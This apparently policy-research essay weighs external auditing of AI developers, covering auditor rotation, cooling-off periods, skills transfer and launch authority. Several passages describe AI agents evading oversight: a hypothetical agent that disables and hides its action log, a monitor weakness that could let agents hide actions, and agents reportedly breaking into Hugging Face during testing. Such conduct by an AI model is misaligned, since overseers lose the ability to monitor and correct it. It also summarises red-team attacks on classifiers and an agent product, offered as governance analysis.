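Most studies of auditors' terms come from places where companies could keep an auditor as long as they liked. Italy introduced compulsory rotation of audit firms in 1975. Under the original rule, a company appointed a firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years.

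Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that compulsory rotation in Italy was expensive and concluded that the evidence did not support it. Incoming auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16% less, so they earned roughly 28% less per hour. Higher fees in later years more than made up for the discount. Outgoing auditors charged 7% more than normal in their last year and worked no less carefully. Companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in a new auditor's first three years than later in the auditor's service.

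The early discount could also make AI evaluators lenient. A new evaluator that takes a developer's first contract at a loss has to keep the developer happy until later fees cover the loss. An appointment with fixed fees for the whole term would remove that reason for leniency.

*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) reports a more encouraging result from the same rule. Among listed Italian companies outside finance from 1985 to 2004, auditors became stricter in the last of their three terms, when they could no longer hope for reappointment. For instance, they had companies recognise losses sooner.

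Both Italian studies found better auditing late in the nine years, but they explain it differently. New auditors may do worse because they don't yet know the client, or they may go easy on it because they want to be reappointed. The working-paper version contains some evidence for the first explanation. When the Italian stock market regulator disciplined audit partners, 58% of the cases concerned partners in the first three years of an engagement. Most companies kept their auditor for the full nine years, so about a third of the cases would have fallen in those years if they had been spread evenly. But some of those partners may have overlooked faults to please a new client in the hope of reappointment.

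A single non-renewable term, if it is long enough, gives an auditor time to learn the company and removes the hope of reappointment. Italy adopted this design in 2006, when it replaced renewable three-year terms with a single nine-year term. An AI developer could do the same on a smaller scale by appointing an evaluator for two years, with no renewal and no early termination except for stated misconduct.

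### Why the findings differ

Some of these studies tracked audit firms and others tracked individual partners. When a firm changes only the partner, it keeps the files and most of the team, so the client loses less than it would by changing firms. But a study that tracks only firms can make long service look harmless even when a partner has become too comfortable with the client.

The effect of changing auditors also depends on whether the company chose to change. In *Auditor tenure and auditor change* (2009), Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found that audit quality tended to improve when Italian companies changed auditors voluntarily, but compulsory changes tended to harm it. A company that changes by choice can wait until it finds a better auditor, while one that has reached a legal limit must take whoever is available. Results from voluntary changes are therefore a poor guide to the effects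 of a compulsory rule.

The relation may not be a straight line, either. *Auditor tenure and the ability to meet or beat earnings forecasts* (2009), which used data from 1988 to 2006, found that companies were more likely to have used accruals to reach analysts' profit forecasts if their auditors had served for either a short or a long time. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes a study by Singer and Zhang of how long errors in company accounts went uncorrected. They found that a fresh look had benefits only within the first ten years of an auditor's service, and that further years made no clear difference.

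Florio reviewed 128 studies of compulsory auditor rotation published between 2000 and 2022. The studies were about evenly split for and against it until 2015, but since then slightly more have found benefits, at least in Europe, Australasia and the Middle East. Most of the Middle Eastern studies, however, used questionnaires, which record opinions of rotation and may reveal little about its effects. Florio concludes that no single rule suits every country.

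The findings about auditors' early years are probably the most useful part of this research for AI. Nearly all the evidence of harm from long service concerns auditors who stayed for years, while the outside engagements at AI companies in 2026 lasted weeks or months. In engagements that short, the evaluators' ignorance of the client is a bigger danger than their familiarity with it. Familiarity could be a problem from the first day if the evaluators and the developer's staff were already friends, but a time limit wouldn't fix that.

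### Rules in finance, nuclear power and banking

Other industries often combine a standing duty with limits on how long a person may serve. Limits on firms are less common.

| Setting | Duty to undergo review | Longest term for a firm | Longest term for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies in the EU | Every year | 10 years, with possible extensions | 7 years for the lead partner |
| Listed companies in the United States | Every year | No limit | 5 years for the lead partner |
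| American nuclear plants | As long as the plant operates | Government does the work | Usually 7 years at one site |
| Large American banks | Continuous | Government does the work | Usually about 5 years for the examiner in charge |

The EU has required rotation of both the audit firm and the audit partner since June 2016. A country may let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, and a firm that has reached its limit must wait four years before auditing that company again. The European Commission had argued that changing the partner was not enough, because a new partner would hesitate to criticise a colleague's earlier work.

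The United States, by contrast, decided against making companies change audit firms. After the Enron scandal, Congress considered compulsory firm rotation but instead asked its investigative office, the GAO, to study it. The GAO doubted that rotation was the most efficient way to make auditors independent, because of the cost and because companies would lose their old auditor's knowledge. According to Florio, the American audit regulator raised the idea again in 2011 and received 684 letters, most of them against it. Two years later the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid compulsory rotation. Some of this opposition came from audit firms and companies with money at stake, but South Korea, which had required firm rotation for four years, also dropped it in 2010 and kept only the rule for partners.

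The closest parallel to an embedded evaluator is the resident inspector at an American nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, posts inspectors at operating plants, where they have an office, walk around the site and watch the daily work. To keep them objective, the commission has long limited each inspector to seven years at one site. This shows that outsiders can keep inspecting a company from the inside indefinitely, as long as the individual inspectors rotate.

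The parallel is weaker in other ways. The commission has a legal right to send inspectors in, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. An inspector who leaves one plant can use most of the same knowledge at dozens of others, but an evaluator who leaves Anthropic can go to only a handful of comparable companies, all of them competitors worried about their secrets. Reactors also change slowly and under detailed rules, so an inspector's experience of a plant stays useful for years. A developer may release several important models in one year and reorganise its safety team in between, so an evaluator there has to keep learning. A seven-year term would give the evaluator much less lasting knowledge, with the same risk of becoming friends with the staff.

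At the largest American banks, government examiners work all year round, and agencies periodically replace the examiner in charge. The new leader inherits colleagues who know the bank. A team of evaluators embedded at an AI developer could work the same way, with the lead evaluator serving a shorter term than the specialists. Replacing the lead helps most because the lead has the most contact with the developer's management and decides how strongly to word the report.

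### Cooling-off periods

A fixed term also creates a problem, because an evaluator whose posting is ending needs another job, and the developer may pay the most for those skills. Italian audit firms became stricter in their last years with a client because they had nothing more to gain from it, but an evaluator who hopes the developer will hire them still has a lot to gain, especially in the last few months.

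A cooling-off period reduces that temptation by making the evaluator wait before joining the developer. American rules generally bar a firm from auditing a company if someone from its audit team became the company's chief executive or finance chief within the past year. Senior bank examiners must likewise wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so former employees of a developer would also have to wait before auditing it. This would keep them from judging safeguards they had recently helped build. The requirement applies from level 2 upwards, but they don't specify the length of the wait in their discussion of auditors' independence, or set a maximum term there for an audit organisation or its lead auditor. At level 3 they want the lead auditor to stay for several years, and they add an oversight body that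 can inspect the audit, which would help if the auditor had grown too comfortable with the developer.

A long wait before former employees can audit their old company could shut out many of the few people who know how its models work. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while somebody else leads the audit. The audit organisation should justify any such exception and disclose it prominently. This compromise is sensible for questions such as how a training system stores its logs, but less suitable for judging whether the employee's old manager takes safety seriously.

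A waiting period doesn't remove every tie between a former employee and the developer. Many former employees hold shares in the developer, which they may be unable to sell quickly while the company remains private. They could still lose money because of a harsh report two years after leaving. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

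Cooling-off periods can also discourage people from becoming evaluators, because they rule out a well-paid next job. An evaluation organisation can reduce this effect by guaranteeing a year of other work after a posting, such as designing new tests. Cooling-off periods may be hard to enforce in California, where courts refuse to uphold most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. A developer could instead promise publicly not to recruit its evaluators for a year after they leave, or the state could put the waiting period into law.

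### When there are too few evaluators to rotate

The shortage of auditors would soon limit compulsory rotation of whole organisations. Suppose AI developers adopted the EU's four-year absence between terms, and only three groups could audit for a particular hazard. Each group would have to serve for at least two years, or the developer would run out of groups before the first could return. With two groups, the minimum would be four years. If one of the three closed or became the developer's adviser, two-year terms would leave the developer with no eligible auditor for two years.

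Changing the people within an organisation is more practical. METR has six people at Anthropic and fewer than 50 full-time staff. If the six served two-year terms, METR would need three replacements a year. With six-month terms it would need twelve, about a quarter of its staff, and would have to keep people with fresh knowledge of Anthropic's secrets away from its work for competitors. Terms of one to two years would probably suit an organisation of this size better.

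The European Commission's objection to partner rotation is stronger here, because a new METR evaluator would be reviewing the work of a close colleague in a small office. Back-checks like those in Gujarat would help, and another organisation could do them every second year without learning the whole company. If only one group understands a hazard, back-checks may be impossible for now. The developer could then keep that group, say openly that nobody else has checked its work, and pay to train a second group.

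The right length of service also depends on how often events worth reviewing occur. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen. An evaluator who stays for four months might see no incidents and no major release, while one who stays for a year would probably see how the company behaves when a test fails shortly before a launch.

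If the same auditor stays for many years, the developer can start to rely on the auditor's memory. AI companies reorganise often and lose staff to each other, so after five years METR might know better than anyone at Anthropic why a certain safeguard exists. If METR then left, Anthropic might remove the safeguard without realising what it was for. New evaluators would expose this gap earlier, because they would ask Anthropic's staff why the safeguard exists and find that nobody knew.

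## Passing skills to the developer's own staff

A developer is less likely to depend on what its auditor remembers if its own staff learn from the auditor during the audit. Staff can trace a fault to its cause, take over the auditor's tests, work beside the auditor or take a training course. The company can also hire evaluators, or its safety team can use a critical report to argue for more money and power. Each of these leaves the company with something different when the auditor goes, and each can fail even while the company keeps repairing faults.

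### Finding the cause of a fault

After patching a vulnerability that an auditor found, engineers still have to work out why the safeguard and their own tests failed, and where else the same cause could do harm. They can then change the faulty design, add a test that would have caught the problem, and write down the explanation for people who join later. The test and the explanation remain after the auditor leaves. This work is tempting to skip because the patch alone is enough for the launch to go ahead.

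Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American and British government testers attacked the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that look for attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The testers fooled an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the text, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for many different harmful requests, which disguised the exchange so that the filters missed it. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

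The restructuring should help against attacks nobody has tried yet, while the patch may stop little more than the false note. But Anthropic's account doesn't show whether its own staff would find the next weakness of either kind.

A fast repair can hide how little the company has learned. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a way to hijack the AI agent itself, the attack worked about half the time.

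OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, which was probably too little time to work out why the company's own testers hadn't tried the combination. The useful lesson was to have people who know conventional hacking and people who know AI attack the product together. If OpenAI's own team could now find a similar combination without CAISI, that would show it had learned this lesson, but OpenAI doesn't report having tried.

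### Taking over the auditor's tests

An auditor can give the developer a test, along with its scoring rules and a list of its known weaknesses. The developer's staff should first run the test on a model the auditor has already tested, to check whether they get the same result. Then they can use it on new models. After that they should try changing it, because a team that only knows how to run the test won't be able to update it when models become too capable for it.

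The UK's AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI used a set of the institute's successful attacks to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement, and it can keep using that set for as long as it likes. But engineers who keep adjusting a monitor until it catches every attack in a set may end up with a monitor that catches only those attacks, which is one reason for auditors to withhold some tests.

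Tests also go out of date. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. A good test of a chatbot may reveal little about the group of AI agents that replaces it a year later, so someone at the company has to be responsible for each test and have time to revise it.

An auditor can also improve a developer's existing tests. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its researchers first retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed their method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days, using data it could obtain.

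One of the most urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the experts on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could affect whether OpenAI classed a new model as highly dangerous. The test did contain a mistake that made models look more capable than they were, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also followed METR's advice to retrain gpt-oss on similar material, using laboratory instructions with deliberate errors. OpenAI can reuse the corrected test and the new training material without METR.

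OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as done, based on reading the paper OpenAI published, which is a weaker check than rerunning the experiments. The sixth was to give clear criteria for classing a model as highly dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. OpenAI also adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for additional tests. The review seems to have done more to make OpenAI better at the tests it was already running than to broaden them.

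Sometimes an outsider and a developer build a tool together. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US agency, developed a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reports 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and runs the classifier on conversations with its model Claude.

The classifier keeps working after the agency's experts leave, but much of the knowledge behind it is probably too sensitive for them to share with Anthropic. If the classifier starts flagging students who ask about a new type of reactor, someone has to decide whether their questions are harmless. Anthropic will still depend on the agency if only the agency's experts can make that decision.

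### Working side by side

Some skills are hard to write down, such as knowing which odd answers from a model are worth investigating. Staff can learn these by working with an evaluator. The evaluator could lead the first round of tests while staff watch, share the second round with them, and then let them lead the third while checking for anything they miss.

OpenAI and the British institute divided the work differently in 2025. The institute's testers attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week from May until August. OpenAI built special configurations for the testers and let them read its monitoring models' reasoning. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led OpenAI to change its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters.

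OpenAI's engineers therefore got a lot of practice at repairing safeguards, while the institute's staff got the practice at breaking them. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns, but doesn't say how many of the institute's findings had already come up in them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that continuing work with outsiders is worth more than a single test. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the government testers during critical periods, and reports that long collaboration helped the testers find more complex faults. Its own staff presumably learned more too, but perhaps only the few who were in the meetings. If those people change jobs without teaching their colleagues, the company loses the skill.

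Staff also have to feel free to talk. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak up and engage with outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. If he is right, OpenAI might learn little from an evaluator even under a generous contract.

The British institute thought that OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger by the end of the work, according to OpenAI. By then, successful universal attacks required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' own posts for details, as does a statement by NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs. The testers' endorsement makes it more likely that the safeguards improved, but it is little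 evidence of what OpenAI's staff could do without the testers' help. METR and Redwood had not even verified OpenAI's repairs after their 2026 review of its monitoring, although one weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions, CNA reports.

### Inspecting factories and training their managers

Studies of factories and other workplaces offer better evidence on inspection and teaching than any yet available from AI companies. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar eligible firms that the agency did not choose.

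The inspected firms went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) added that there was evidence that the fall lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove firms out of business.

Injuries stayed down after the inspection, which counts against the fear that outside checks make companies lazy. If the firms had left safety to the inspector, injuries should have risen again. But a developer could come to rely on evaluators who work in its offices in a way that a firm can't rely on an inspector who visits once.

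The study also can't show whether anyone at the firms became better at finding hazards. Levine gives three possible reasons for the improvement: a firm may have fixed the problem behind a violation, the inspector may have given it useful information, or the visit may have made people more aware of safety. As with the plants in Gujarat, a firm can remove one danger without its staff getting better at spotting others.

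These firms had 34 employees on average, and the inspectors enforced established rules about familiar dangers. An AI developer has thousands of employees, some of whom know more than its auditor, and there are no settled rules for the risks. An AI auditor may therefore have less to teach than a safety inspector at a small workshop. Cal/OSHA also ran advisory visits, but Levine and his colleagues didn't study those, so their results can't show whether teaching would have worked better than inspection.

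From 2009, Nike offered its clothing suppliers' managers an eight-week course in lean manufacturing, a way of organising production that reduces waste and has workers check the quality of their own output. The suppliers paid the tuition, and the course took place inside a working factory in Sri Lanka. The managers then went home and tried the system on one production line, adding one element at a time. Nike's staff later visited to certify that the lines met eight requirements. An AI evaluator could follow much the same plan to pass a skill to a developer's staff.

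*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) followed more than 300 of Nike's suppliers in 11 developing countries. Adopting lean manufacturing reduced failing grades for labour standards by 15 percentage points. A factory failed if it had at least one serious violation, such as more than a tenth of its employees working 60 to 72 hours a week. Nike audited the factories whether or not they took part, so the study in effect compared training plus audits with audits alone.

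The likely reason for the improvement is less encouraging for AI safety. The course didn't teach labour rules. Distelhorst and colleagues think managers treated workers better because they had spent money training them and now needed them to stay and care about quality. If the managers had mainly become more competent, health and safety should have improved too, but the researchers found no clear effect there. They also found no improvement in labour standards in China.

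The study has weaker controls than the California one. Nike didn't choose the factories at random, and generally trained larger ones that it already worked with. Nike's own staff carried out between a third and a half of the audits that measured the result. The researchers allowed for lasting differences between factories and checked whether the trained ones had already been improving, but something else could have changed at those factories at the same time as the training.

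An AI developer should probably have its staff learn the safety skill itself and give their managers a reason to use it. A general course on running an efficient testing department might speed up launches without making anyone better at noticing when a model is deceptive.

I looked for cases of outside checks displacing internal effort, but neither of these studies measured that.

According to Distelhorst and colleagues, audits alone were disappointing partly because a brand's compliance staff would ask a factory for shorter working hours while the brand's buyers asked for lower prices and changed orders at the last minute. Similarly, a developer's safety staff could learn everything an auditor has to teach while the product team sets launch dates that leave no time to use it.

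Auditors can inspect and teach on the same visit. *Ethical Supply Chains*, a summary of the Nike study and another on farming, describes a retailer that succeeded in improving its growers' environmental practices. It credits this partly to audit visits by highly trained staff who also built up the growers' skills. This explanation comes from interviews, which are weaker evidence than a comparison between growers who had these visits and growers who had ordinary ones. An AI developer that did the same would need a different auditor the next year, so that nobody judged their own advice.

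### Hiring the evaluators

The quickest way to bring an evaluator's skills into the company is to hire the evaluator. For as long as that person stays, the company has everything they know, including habits that no handover document would mention. But hiring them may weaken the company's next audit. If Anthropic hired two of METR's six embedded evaluators, it would add two testers to its thousands of employees, while METR's team would lose a third of its members. METR's work with other developers could also suffer.

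The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that expertise in both AI and a field such as biosecurity is rare and requires dedicated training. A developer could hire a virologist with no experience of AI and pay an evaluation group to teach them how to test models. This would take longer than poaching an evaluator, but it would increase the number of people with both kinds of expertise. The evaluation group might be reluctant, since a developer with a strong biology team may buy fewer tests.

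### Using a compliance review to strengthen the safety team

A safety team may know what is wrong but lack the money or power to fix it. Suppose a company's safety framework promises constant monitoring of its AI agents, but the monitoring team can cover only weekdays. The team asked for four more people and got none. An outside reviewer then tells the board that the company breaks its promise every weekend. The chief executive has to hire the people or explain to the directors why not. If the board insists, the team will still have the four new positions after the reviewer leaves, and the company may also keep a rule against launching agents without weekend monitoring.

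Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that developers voluntarily hire outsiders to check whether the developers follow their own frameworks. Such a review doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

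They also suggest giving employees a lightly redacted version of the report. An engineer on another team could then see how the reviewer found a gap and look for the same gap in their own work.

The pressure may not last. A company can move its new safety staff to product work after the review, or weaken its framework so that next year's reviewer has less to find. Homewood and colleagues say staff may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, because their pay depends on the company's success, or because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue. They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and strong protection for whistleblowers.

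Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could save money by reviewing itself and fixing what it finds before the outside auditor arrives. To do this, staff would have to learn how to do a review, and the auditor's report would then show them what they had missed. But the internal review could become a rehearsal, in which staff tidy the records and agree on their answers.

A reviewer could also grade how mature each of the company's processes is. An ordinary check might record only that the company ran its biology test before a launch. A maturity grade could also reflect whether a second person knows how to run the test and whether the team improves it after each use. This would come closest to measuring internal safety capacity. But Homewood and colleagues don't include maturity grades in any of the three packages they outline for companies. The two more demanding ones rely on checking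 individual controls every 12 months.

Those packages would pair one of the Big Four accounting firms with an evaluation group or with experts on particular hazards. A developer might learn better record-keeping from the accountants and better testing from the specialists.

### Outsourcing and proposals to build capacity

Like Brundage and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety processes but do not replace them. But it also recommends what it calls supplementation, in which outsiders design tests the company lacks the expertise to design, or add capacity during busy periods. The Forum says this gives developers access to experts "without maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain".

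Outsourcing makes sense for some hazards. A company that needs a specialist in nuclear materials for three weeks a year can't keep one busy for the rest of the year. Outsourcing is harder to defend for cybersecurity or deception, which matter for every major release. If an AI agent escapes outside working hours, the company shouldn't have to wait for a contractor to call back. The Forum's members are developers, who would save money by keeping their teams small.

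None of the laws and bills described so far requires auditors to teach or a developer's staff to learn from them. The EU Code of Practice comes closest with its rule on adequate staff and money. Other texts mention capacity or suggest ways to build it, but only as options or hopes.

| Source | Exact words | Who would gain skills |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | "targeted capacity-building programs to expand expertise" | Outside assessors |
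| Anthropic, on its deal with Accenture | "building capacity in this area" | Not specified; possibly Accenture |
| Homewood and colleagues, on preparing for a review | "complete an internal compliance review in advance" | The developer's staff |
| Homewood and colleagues, on how to assess compliance | "check if each process meets a target level of maturity" | The developer's staff, if managers act on the grades |

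A single sentence in a contract could require more, for instance that two of the developer's employees repeat the auditor's main test without help during the last month of the project.

### Measuring whether the company has improved

A developer can find out whether its staff are catching up with the auditor by comparing what each finds. Before the audit, the company's team lists every fault it knows about and gives the list to someone neutral. The auditor then works without seeing the list. Afterwards, the two sides count how many of the faults the auditor found were already on it.

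The numbers in this example are invented.

| Year | Faults the auditor found | Already on the company's list | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 41–77% |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 61–91% |

The company's staff seem to have become much better, but 25 findings a year are too few to establish that. The intervals show that both results are reasonably consistent with a company that knew about 70% of such faults in both years. At that rate, luck alone would produce a gap of five or more faults between the years, in either direction, about one time in six.

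The auditor would have to find roughly 80 faults a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 80%. Counting ten versions of one trick as ten faults wouldn't help, because a company that knows one version probably knows the others.

Comparing the company's findings with the auditor's can overstate the company's skill if the two share blind spots, even when there are many findings. Suppose the model in year 2 has 60 faults, and both teams know how to look for the same 30 but not the other 30. The company finds 24 and the auditor finds 25, with 20 in common. The company scores 80% on the comparison because it found 20 of the auditor's 25 faults, but it found only 40% of all the faults in the model.

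Ecologists use a similar overlap between two catches to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Here their method would give an estimate of 24 × 25 / 20 = 30 faults, half the true number, because it can't account for faults that neither search can find.

Successful teaching can make the problem worse, because staff who learn the auditor's methods also come to overlook the faults the auditor misses. Their score could then approach 100% while entire kinds of fault remain. A different auditor should therefore make the comparison every few years. The company should also check its old lists against faults that users, attackers or other developers discover later.

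Repeat findings are easier to interpret. If the auditor reports in year 1 that a filter misses harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts, and in year 2 that a new filter misses them too, the company fixed the first filter without learning enough from it. Even two or three such repeats would be a good reason to ask how engineers pass on what they learn.

Time to repair should run from the first report until someone outside the repair team has confirmed that the fix works. The company should separately track faults that its own staff found, because managers may respond faster to a government tester than to their own staff. Quick patches also shorten the time to repair, so the company should record how often engineers went on to find the cause of the fault.

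Better record-keeping can make an incident count rise even when safety hasn't worsened. Inspections often led firms to keep fuller records, so Levine and his colleagues avoided the firms' own injury logs. A developer that improves its monitoring will probably record more incidents at first, which isn't in itself a sign of failure.

The company can measure staff authority by recording each time a safety lead asks to delay a launch, who decides and what happens. A year without requests could mean that the lead had no concerns or had given up asking. A drill would reveal more. With the board's agreement, the auditor could report an invented but serious fault the evening before a launch, then see whether anyone on the safety team can stop the launch without first finding the chief executive.

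## Deciding who has the final say

A drill like that shows whether anyone inside the company can stop a launch. An outside auditor may understand a fault better than anyone at the company but have no vote on what to do about it, and whoever does decide may not understand the auditor's report. Following one finding from discovery to decision, and noting everyone who could delay it, helps show who is in control.

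Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers, two weeks before a launch, that a new AI agent sometimes switches off the log of its own actions and then hides that it did so. This happened in 3 of 200 test runs, so the true rate is plausibly between about 0.5% and 4%. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day and it behaved as it did in the tests, it would hide its actions roughly 5,000 to 40,000 times a day. The engineers think a proper fix would take two months.

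| Arrangement | Who decides about the launch | What happens if nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor advises management | Usually the chief executive | The agent launches |
| The auditor reports to a board committee | Directors, if they have the power to delay it | The agent launches |
| The auditor reports to a regulator that can act | The company, until the regulator steps in | The agent launches, and the regulator may restrict it later |
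| The company needs the auditor's approval | The auditor, or an official who relies on its report | The launch waits |

### Advice to management

The evaluator reports a problem to a contact on the safety team, the safety lead raises it at the launch meeting, and the chief executive decides whether to launch. The contact may ask for another thousand test runs, which sounds careful but would delay the results until after the launch. The safety lead may describe the problem as a rare logging fault. Or the chief executive may fully understand the problem and launch anyway because a competitor is about to launch.

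Most embedded evaluators in 2026 work this way. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Dario Amodei wants them to verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess alignment, but he doesn't list stopping a model among their tasks. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without approval, so Anthropic could be embarrassed if it ignored them, but readers might not learn of the problem until customers were already using the agent.

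Advice does have an advantage for learning, because it goes to the people who can fix the fault, and engineers may speak more freely to someone who can't block their project.

### A report to a board committee

If the board has the final say, the evaluator sends the finding to directors, for instance those on the board committee that the White House Accord calls for, and they can order a delay. Management may edit the report before directors see it, or the launch may come before the committee's next meeting. Directors may also not know whether 3 failures in 200 is a lot. If only the executive who wants to launch explains it to them, that executive largely controls the decision. The committee could avoid this by hiring its own technical adviser, but directors would still have to justify a two-month delay to shareholders.

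Oversight may also need to start before launch. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them. By launch, an agent that hides its actions might already be writing the company's code. They propose that developers set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise internal use, with technical monitoring and human review. This would keep both skill and authority inside the company, but management could undermine the oversight if it chose the members of both bodies.

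### A report to a regulator that can act

The evaluator's report goes to a public agency with legal powers over the company. The European Union already has a similar arrangement. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply.

The finding could stall because the evaluator words it too mildly, because nobody at the agency can judge it, or because the company challenges the agency in court. Meanwhile, the company can launch the agent. A recall six months later would protect future users, but it couldn't undo a cyberattack or retrieve a model whose files anyone could download.

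### Approval before training or release

If the company needs the evaluator's approval to launch, the product team gains nothing by stalling. A manager at the evaluator may still soften or drop a finding to keep the client. The evaluator might also accept a hasty filter and approve the launch on condition that a better fix follows. False alarms would also do more harm, because an error in the evaluator's test could keep a safe and useful model off the market for months. The company would need a quick way to appeal to someone competent.

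Approval before training is harder to decide well because there is no finished model to test. The approver would have to judge from smaller models, the training plan and the company's security. It could also set points during training at which the company must stop and test. But requiring approval only before release can be too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during internal testing, when such a rule would not yet have required outside approval. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reports that OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test for its Astra model before wider use inside the company, but OpenAI runs that test itself.

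### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from government

In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory third-party testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could do the testing or authorise private bodies to do it. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei wants to limit that power to the four dangers and protect it against political favouritism.

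Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published alongside the essay, explains how this might work. Under the options that Anthropic (2026) sets out, the evaluator publishes a review and a government agency decides on penalties. The agency could act in four situations:

- The company has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
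- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from its models as deployed, even with safeguards.

The agency could then fine the company or forbid it to release further models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. This is closer to enforcement after a violation than to aviation's approval system, in which a new aircraft design needs a certificate before it carries passengers. Anthropic also suggests governments could begin with a lighter version.

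One of Anthropic's optional limits on the agency would stop it from acting on its own view of the risk. If the evaluator wrote that the agent's hidden actions were worrying but fell short of a significant risk of catastrophe, officials who disagreed would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, conflicted, or short of time or access. This would restrain a government that wanted to punish a disfavoured company, but it could also let a private evaluator, perhaps one the developer had chosen, decide whether the government could act at all. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, which would help if there were enough of them.

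A second option would make the agency go to court for each penalty. In an emergency, it could impose a temporary penalty, which would lapse unless a court upheld it in time.

Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, who also criticised OpenAI's pilot, objected that the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. A bar that high could leave the government with a legal power it could almost never use.

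OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI, the government's testing centre, could do the work. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

CAISI might report that the agent hides its actions, and OpenAI could publish the report and still launch on schedule. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, compares the arrangement to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She also points out that the deadline makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests that a missed deadline could instead trigger a short extension. A draft House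 bill implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, but she thinks finding staff would be harder than finding money because AI companies pay so well.

OpenAI renewed its call for compulsory national rules on 9 September. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wants Congress to act before it adjourns and wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He promises that OpenAI will itself stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. But he recommends the June blueprint and doesn't ask for a government veto. OpenAI can therefore sincerely support compulsory testing while keeping the final say.

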